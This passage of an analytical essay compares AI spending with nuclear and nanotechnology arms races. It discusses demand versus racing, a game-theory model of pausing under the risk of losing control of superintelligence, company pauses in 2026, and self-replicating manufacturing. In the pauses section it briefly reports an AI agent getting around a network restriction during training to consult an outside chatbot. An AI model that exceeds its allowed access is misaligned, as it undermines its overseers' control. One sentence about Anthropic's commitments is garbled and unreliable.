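Race-driven investment may be subsidizing some of this demand. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned, and investors covered the difference. A customer who pays $1 for work that costs $2 might not want it at the full price. But the loss doesn't prove that OpenAI sells its services below cost, because it also includes the cost of developing the next model. Anthropic's sales are harder to attribute to a subsidy, since the company came close to covering its operating costs.

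Suppliers are also investing in their customers. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of its stock, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Google and Nvidia, which both sell Anthropic what it needs to expand, took $10 billion each. Money that goes from a chip maker to an AI company and back can make demand for chips look stronger than it is. That doesn't explain what thousands of other businesses pay Anthropic, although five customers supply about a quarter of its revenue and could cut back.

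Rivalry also affects prices. OpenAI regained momentum in 2026 partly by cutting prices after falling behind Anthropic. It told investors that cheaper models had increased usage and that it might cut prices again, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Some customers are therefore using more AI as a result of the two companies' competition. That use can still be worthwhile, but nobody knows how much would remain if prices covered all costs.

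The long-term commitments are harder to justify by present sales. Anthropic's equal 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Its infrastructure contracts can require payment for years, even for capacity it doesn't use, while most of its customers can stop buying much sooner. If revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, it would more than quadruple in a year, and the contracts would look sensible. But growth had already slowed from over 140 percent the quarter before, and OpenAI's experience in October and November suggests that growth can stop suddenly.

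### Why nobody stockpiles models

Each year's production of warheads added to a country's arsenal because the old ones could still destroy cities. AI models do not accumulate this way, because a model is a file that its owner can copy onto any number of available chips. A second identical model adds nothing, and a better one soon replaces the first. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September 2026, and by the end of November its latest model was GPT-6.2.

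Chips and data centres can accumulate, but so far they have been scarce. Anthropic told investors that it had sought more computing power than cloud providers were willing to supply. Electricity is another limit. Sam Altman wants OpenAI to add a gigawatt of infrastructure every week, but companies would run short of power stations long before they could sustain that pace.

But a shortage can come before a surplus. The American armed forces were short of high-yield bombs in 1956, not long before the stockpile more than doubled. Scarcity can even encourage overbuilding, since a company that has been refused computing power has good reason to sign a long contract for more than it expects to need.

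An AI race can still produce excess when models are replaced quickly. A company may have only one leading model at a time but replace it more often than its customers would like, because a rival has just released a better one. The waste would then be the cost of repeated training, which would not show up as a stockpile.

More efficient models alone are unlikely to end the build-up of data centres, though some people expect them to slow it. Efficiency lowers prices, and if a task needs half as many chips, total demand for chips still rises when customers more than double their use. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, costs half as much as two of the company's other models and is meant for processing invoices and other high-volume tasks. Companies may find many more such tasks worth automating at that price. The extra computing would be used, so it wouldn't be excess in that sense.

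### The small military share

Armed forces bought the nuclear arsenals but buy little of today's AI. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, disputes that the United States and China are in an AI arms race. His reason, given in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, is that AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the US defence budget. He calls the rivalry an "adoption competition", in which success depends on how well each country's armed forces learn to use AI.

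The 1 percent figure is rough because it depends on what counts as AI. Counting the full price of an autonomous drone gives a higher number than counting only its software. But even if the figure is off by a lot, private spending is still far larger. If the defence budget is about a trillion dollars, 1 percent is $10 billion, while five technology companies planned to invest roughly $700 billion in 2026.

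In Scharre's view, working out how to use a technology matters more in a military revolution than getting it first or having the best version. Militaries faced this problem with both tanks and aircraft. In a recent example of clever use beating expensive equipment, Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats that sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. A country that competes by finding better uses for its weapons has less reason to keep buying more of them than one that judges its arsenal against the enemy's missile count.

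The small budget share is weaker evidence than it looks, because armies can use AI that private companies have paid to develop. A government could race by encouraging those companies, and little of the cost would appear in its defence accounts. A small budget can also support a huge arsenal, as it did in the United States by the mid-1970s.

Scharre worries about a different race, over speed. Commanders may not want machines to decide when to fire, but they could lose to an enemy whose machines decide faster. He compares this with automated share trading, where programs react within milliseconds and have caused sudden crashes. Stock exchanges can halt trading, but he sees no good way to call a timeout in a war. If each side had to be faster than the other, both could end up with more capability than safety allows, past the point where people can control events, though Scharre thinks this would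 take decades.

Software is also harder to measure than hardware. Two countries can count each other's tanks, but they may not learn whose drone software is better until they fight. Until then, each could overestimate the other, as the Americans did with Soviet bombers and missiles.

### When a pause would pay

Even if demand explains much of the spending, governments might still push AI further than is safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when a state would be better off pausing, and challenges the common view that self-interest always favours racing. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Its co-authors include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

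Two states each choose to race or to pause. If a state that races wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its superintelligence and both states suffer. A state that pauses takes every precaution and can still win, but more slowly. The choice depends on four variables:

- the capability gap, Δ, which is how far one state is ahead;
- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
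- the cost of losing control, C, where a safe win is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the result less predictable from the states' capabilities.

Let s be the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and q the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A state should pause if its rival does when

```
C ≥ W / (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1,    where B = (1 − s) / σ
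```

and it should pause even if its rival races when

```
C ≥ s × W / (1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1
```

Suppose two equal states would get nothing from losing and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If one cheats by racing while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent, but winning might mean losing control of the AI. Cheating stops being worthwhile when losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. The table gives results for other cases.

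| Case | A joint pause is stable if C is at least | Pausing is the only stable outcome if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize for winning (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| One state leads by 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

In the first case, both states race if C is below 1.6, a range Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, which they call Trust, both would rather pause together, but each will race if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, which they call Safe Harmony, each would pause whatever the other did. The second threshold is high because a state that paused alone would cut the chance of disaster only from 15 to 12 percent, since its racing rival would probably win.

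If one state has a clear lead of 0.2, the follower has a 12 percent chance of winning when both pause and a 38 percent chance if it races alone. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best to pause and the follower does best to race, which the paper calls Subversion. Above 3.6, the leader will pause whatever the follower does, and the follower then has no reason to race.

Unlike in the "suicide region", the severity of a disaster affects each state's choice here, because a state that pauses might still win and produce a safe superintelligence.

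That assumption may make a moratorium look better than it is. A government could reasonably think that a real pause would leave everyone without superintelligence, perhaps for decades. If a joint pause were worth nothing to either state and a lone racer were sure to win, a state would gain by cheating until C reached 0.85/0.15, or 5.7, instead of 1.6. The 15 percent risk is also a judgment based on surveys of researchers. If the risk were 5 percent, the model's threshold for a stable pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

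Someone who expects uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone might put C far above any of these thresholds. But governments act on their own estimates, and leaders facing an election may care more about the next few years. Roussel and colleagues argue that official concern is rising, citing the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the AI safety institutes that followed. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which shows that official concern can also fall.

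### The pauses of 2026

Companies stopped some work in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

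In September an OpenAI agent got around a network restriction during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

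The pauses suggest that a company will accept some delay when it thinks the danger is immediate. But they were voluntary, and OpenAI's came after things had gone wrong. OpenAI was selling new models again within weeks, including Terra in October. A company that is willing to stop for two weeks may not be willing to stop for two years.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation among governments. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the evaluators and that Altman promised to do the same. Neither promise limits how fast a company can train its next model.

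Six weeks later Anthropic filed to sell shares, and in November it raised about $79 billion for itself, partly to pay for more computing power. Safety advocates protested outside its headquarters, and an open letter quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* called the share sale a "reckless attempt to amass power". Amodei's position is more consistent than his critics suggest, because he had asked companies to slow down together, and a company can want that while preparing to compete. But that also means we can learn little from his essay about what Anthropic will do if other companies refuse.

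Governments could make a joint slowdown more credible. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Talks could help a lot if the two countries are in the Trust world, where each mainly needs to know that the other will hold back, but they would do little under Preemption, where each would race even if it were certain the other had paused.

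Trump's statements point towards Preemption. In the same week, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026). He may think losing control is unlikely, or that losing to China would be nearly as bad. But a leader who expects to negotiate might also say this to get a better deal.

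### Telling demand from racing

The two explanations of AI spending predict different responses when a rival falls behind. In the contest model, a company that spends 25 against an equal rival should cut its spending to 16 if the rival drops to 4. If demand is driving the spending, the stronger company should instead spend more to serve customers who leave the weaker one.

OpenAI's difficulties in late 2026 offer a chance to check whether demand or racing drives Anthropic's spending on computing. Demand is the better explanation if Anthropic's computing costs keep rising with its own revenue while OpenAI struggles. If Anthropic's sales hold up but it slows its development of new models, it was probably racing. Separate figures for training new models and running existing ones would make this much easier to judge, since the cost of running models depends more closely on customer use.

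OpenAI's behaviour so far looks more like racing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a report that OpenAI now expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, more than it had planned, even though its sales are below target. But it had signed many of its computing contracts before sales stalled, and two months is too short for it to change course. Google also complicates the comparison, because its new Neon model is gaining customers and could give Anthropic reason to keep racing even if OpenAI dropped out.

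## Would a nanotechnology race overshoot?

Both superpowers had to build reactors and enrichment plants before they could make warheads, and AI companies have to wait for chips and power stations. Molecular manufacturing would remove much of this delay, because its factories could build more factories. Nobody has made it work, and some scientists think it is impossible.

### What Drexler proposed

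The central machine in the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* is the assembler, a device smaller than a living cell. Its arm follows instructions on a molecular tape to add atoms, or small groups of atoms, to a structure. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's estimate of how fast self-copying machines could multiply. He assumed a system of a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second, so each copy takes 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be over 68 billion copies. If made mostly of carbon, they would together weigh little more than a milligram. Another 30 doublings, which take about eight hours, would bring their total weight to more than a tonne.

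Later designs replaced the free-floating assembler with a nanofactory, a box in which fixed machines make tiny blocks and join them into larger products, including another nanofactory. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a think tank that Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix founded, promoted this design. Phoenix wrote in the Federation of American Scientists' *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) that such a system could double its capacity in hours. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005), Treder described a slower appliance that makes its own weight in products every day.

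Most of what people now call nanotechnology consists of materials and devices with features smaller than about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The physicist Jürgen Altmann's *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005) lists magnetic disk heads, catalysts and cosmetics among its first products. Ordinary industrial equipment makes these products, which cannot themselves manufacture anything. Drexler eventually stopped using the word for his own, different proposal and called it "atomically precise manufacturing", according to a book review on Fourmilab.

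### Whether it could work

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley wrote in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". He argued that an assembler's fingers would be too thick to work in such a small space, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that an assembler wouldn't need fingers, since enzymes and the ribosomes that make proteins in cells already bring reactive molecules together in the right position. Smalley answered that this machinery works in water and can't make most of the materials an engineer would want. Cells do make some minerals, however, according to the Federation of American Scientists article.

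Altmann thought the exchange settled little. He knew of no peer-reviewed paper that criticised the basic concept, but he also wrote that mainstream scientists had practically ignored it, so the lack of a refutation is weak evidence that it works. In 2006 a US National Research Council committee reviewed the proposal, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems would be, and recommended experiments to find out.

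Twenty years later, no one has publicly demonstrated a machine that builds copies of itself from simple chemicals. Scientists can move single atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, call an important step, but a factory would have to place trillions of them. Drexler suggested protein engineering as a starting point in 1981, and researchers can now design new proteins with AI, but a designed protein is still a long way from a programmable factory. Phoenix predicted in 2003 that molecular manufacturing might arrive within ten years, a date that has passed, and would almost certainly arrive by 2033.

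### A kilogram that doubles every day

Even Treder's slower rate would produce enormous growth. If a country started with one kilogram of equipment that makes its own weight every day, and used all the output as more equipment, it would have 2^20 kilograms, or 1,049 tonnes, after 20 days. The table also shows the power required if each kilogram of output takes 15 kilowatt-hours, about as much as smelting a kilogram of aluminium. This figure is only illustrative, because nobody knows the real one.

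| Day | Equipment | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 kilogram | 0.6 kilowatts |
| 10 | 1 tonne | 640 kilowatts |
| 20 | 1,049 tonnes | 655 megawatts |
| 30 | 1.07 million tonnes | 671 gigawatts |
| 40 | 1.1 billion tonnes | 687 terawatts |

By day 30 the equipment would need more electricity than the United States uses. By day 40 it would need more than 30 times the world's total energy use, so growth has to stop before then. The country could make its own solar panels, but at an average of 50 watts per square metre, it would need about 13,000 square kilometres of them by day 30, nearly the area of Connecticut. Ten doublings later, the panels would cover more land than China has. Cutting the energy the process uses by 90% would delay the limit by only about three days.

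Raw materials would run short too. On day 30 the equipment would consume over a million tonnes a day, roughly twice the world's daily output of ethylene, the main raw material for plastics. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud (1997) thinks advanced systems could draw materials from their surroundings, but he expects early ones to need specialised chemicals. A country would have to build conventional plants to make those chemicals.

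Waste heat limits the speed of copying, because nearly all the energy that goes into the equipment would come out as heat. At one doubling a day, each kilogram would give off about 600 watts, less than a toaster. At Drexler's rate of one doubling every 1,000 seconds, it would give off 54 kilowatts, enough to bring a kilogram of cold water to the boil in about six seconds. Doubling that fast would require either very good cooling or a process that uses far less energy per kilogram than smelting aluminium.

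These limits would stop the growth too late to keep an arsenal small. A thousand tonnes of equipment could make a million one-kilogram drones a day and needs only one medium-sized power station.

### Why a race might follow

According to Altmann, Drexler was already warning in *Engines of Creation* that a state with replicating assemblers could rapidly build large numbers of advanced weapons. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, explained why rivals would feel they had to do the same.

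He first considered how far behind a late start would leave a rival. Between 1957 and 1962 the American stockpile grew by about 11 warheads a day, so a rival that began an identical program three days later would have been about 33 warheads behind. If equipment doubles daily, a rival that starts three days late has only an eighth as much as the leader for as long as both keep growing at that rate.

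The lead shrinks once both sides reach a limit. Suppose each switches to making weapons when it has 1,000 tonnes of equipment. On the day the follower switches, the leader already has 3,000 tonnes of weapons and the follower has none. The leader is ahead by two to one after three days, and by only 11 to 10 after a month. Both governments would therefore know that the leader has the most to gain from attacking in the first few days.

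Gubrud doubts that any country would get far enough ahead to disarm its rivals safely, because several countries would probably develop the technology at about the same time. But he thinks the fear of such a lead is the most compelling reason to expect a race. A country that fell behind might worry about insect-sized machines disabling its missiles, or about sensors scattered through the oceans finding its submarines. Britain and China could stop at a few hundred warheads because they trusted that some would survive an attack. If they lost that confidence, the obvious response would be to build more. Gubrud can imagine stockpiles in the millions, since the technology could also help make nuclear weapons. He believes the superpowers could have built several times as many warheads as they did without ruining their economies, but had no reason to.

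Larger forces could also leave less warning of an attack. If both sides fill the same stretch of ocean or orbit with small weapons, the average distance between neighbours falls with the cube root of the number of weapons. With a thousand times as many, that distance would be a tenth as long, and a surprise attack would take about a tenth of the time. Both countries would be less safe, even if neither gained an advantage.

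CRN's arguments are mostly about what rivals could find out. In a 2003 report, quoted in KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003), CRN expected weapons to be "small, cheap, powerful, and very numerous". During the Cold War, satellite counts of missile silos eventually corrected American estimates of the missile gap, but a satellite couldn't count drones in a warehouse. Treder adds that rapid prototyping would let a country test new designs quickly and then produce large numbers overnight, making it nearly impossible for its neighbours to know how much war-making capacity it would soon have.

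Altmann, who is sometimes cited alongside these writers, mainly studied nearer-term military nanotechnology, such as tiny sensors and robots. He considered molecular manufacturing possible in principle but set it aside for lack of space. He found motives for an arms race in practically every use of the nearer-term technology, and was especially worried about small armed robots that a country could hide on its rival's territory before a war. He proposed banning nearly all mobile devices smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres, partly because inspectors can check for objects they can see.

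The weapons these writers feared have shown little sign of appearing so far. Kosal found in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that the suggestion of a new class of weapons that would change world politics "remains to be realized". HCSS's *Future Issue Nanotechnology* (2009), a Dutch review of 59 studies of the future, called it unclear whether new nanotechnology weapons would start an arms race.

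### When the excess is the capacity to build

A country's current nuclear stockpile is a fair guide to what it will have next year. Even China's current build-up is slow enough for other governments to notice and respond. If a country had nanotechnology equipment that doubled every day, its stockpile this month would be a very poor guide to what it would have next month.

Suppose two countries agree to own no more than ten tonnes of weapons each. Each also has 1,000 tonnes of civilian equipment that makes houses and solar panels, and could use it to produce a hundred times its permitted weapons in a day by loading a different design. Their stockpiles may be no larger than deterrence requires, but their capacity exceeds what safety requires. Each government has to plan for the weapons its rival could have tomorrow, so the rival's small stockpile wouldn't reassure it. Gubrud thinks countries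 that could cheaply build many more weapons would be unlikely to hold back for long.

Limiting the equipment itself would help less than one might expect. If it doubles daily, the time a country needs to reach a given amount is

```
days = log2(amount wanted / amount allowed)
```

A country allowed one tonne could have 1,000 tonnes in ten days. Cutting its allowance to one kilogram would extend this only to 20 days, so monthly inspections would be too late in either case. Inspectors might do better to watch the supply of power and chemicals, since a factory that uses 655 megawatts is hard to hide.

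Gubrud suggests that countries let treaty partners monitor their territory to confirm that nobody is building large numbers of weapons or preparing the facilities to make them. He thinks this would have to begin before a crisis. Phoenix suggests that a single international program to develop the technology might be the safest course. Either plan would be far more intrusive than the inspections under New START.

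### Could cheap production supply defences instead?

Umbrello and Baum think the fear of an arms race may be overstated. Of about 200 countries, they count ten that have built nuclear weapons and only two that raced without a clear limit. This is a good reason not to treat a race as inevitable, but nuclear weapons are expensive and need rare materials, and molecular manufacturing would remove much of that constraint. China supports their view better, because it had enough material for many more warheads and chose not to make them.

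They also expect governments to use the technology mainly for precise conventional weapons, because most armed forces already prefer them to weapons of mass destruction. Cheaper precision weapons could make it easier for the United States and Russia to give up nuclear ones. But such weapons might be able to destroy nuclear missiles before launch, and Altmann warns that a conventional threat to nuclear forces would be strongly destabilising. A country that feared such an attack would be less willing to disarm.

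Cheap production would help defenders in other ways. Umbrello and Baum mention better sensors and faster vaccine development, and Gubrud describes deep shelters for a whole population that machines could dig in days. The Pentagon's 1964 study found that shelters were the cheapest way to save lives in a nuclear war. But building them would create another security dilemma. Gubrud points out that a rival would find the digging alarming, because a country with good shelters has less to fear from retaliation.

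Lower prices also don't favour defence if attack gets cheaper at the same rate. Suppose it takes ten kilograms of interceptors to stop one kilogram of missiles. The defender still needs ten times the mass, however cheap a kilogram becomes. It could make up the difference by starting a little over three days earlier while equipment doubles daily, but not once both sides have run out of power or materials. Whether cheap production makes countries safer therefore depends on how much defence it takes to stop a given amount of attack, and nobody can calculate that for weapons that don't exist.

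### Would abundance remove the motive?

Drexler's later writing, especially *Radical Abundance* (2013), is more hopeful. If countries could make almost everything they need from common materials, they would have less reason to fight over oil, ores or land. He still discusses the danger of an arms race, but his work with Dennis Pamlin, cited by Umbrello and Baum, suggests that a race may never happen or may not end in war.

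This argument is reasonable for wars of conquest, because an attacker has less reason to invade when it could make the same goods at home. It is much weaker for wars that start from fear. In the 1959 RAND example, Soviet leaders decide whether to strike first by comparing only expected deaths, so plentiful resources wouldn't change their decision.

Abundance could even weaken some reasons for peace. Treder argues that self-sufficient countries would no longer need to trade with each other, which would leave military security as their main concern. Gubrud expects new disputes over the oceans, Antarctica and space, because the technology would make their resources easier to reach.

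Abundance might still make governments less hostile, and so less frightening to their rivals, but it would also make weapons cheaper. In Richardson's model, two identical countries with a grievance of 10, a cost drag of 1 and a reaction strength of 0.5 each stop arming at a level of 20. If abundance halves the grievance but cheaper production cuts the cost drag to 0.6, each stops at 50. Grievance would have to fall by four fifths from its original level to bring them back to 20. If the cost drag falls to 0.5 or below, the race never settles while any grievance remains. Abundance would therefore ease a security rivalry only if it reduced hostility much faster than it reduced the cost of arming.

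### What depends on the technology

The claim that a small stockpile reassures nobody holds only if equipment can quickly make nearly all of its own parts. If molecular manufacturing were useful only for special materials or medicines, military production would still grow at the pace of ordinary industry. The doubling time matters as much as whether copying is possible. Suppose a government takes six months to notice a rival's build-up and start its own. If the equipment doubles once a year, the delay leaves the government behind by a factor of 1.4, and if it doubles once a month, by a factor of 64. If it doubles every day, the rival reaches its physical limits months before the government starts.

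Some of the danger doesn't depend on Drexler's chemistry. Gubrud argued in 1997 that a production system run entirely by advanced AI could also copy itself, though probably much more slowly than assemblers would. A race could therefore produce a dangerous excess of manufacturing capacity even if assemblers are impossible, but rivals would have more time to respond. Altmann's concerns about small armed robots don't require self-copying equipment at all.

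A research race could also begin before anyone knows whether the technology works. Gubrud expects a race to start once governments think they could build assemblers with about five years of effort. If they are wrong, they will have spent a great deal of money without producing any weapons.
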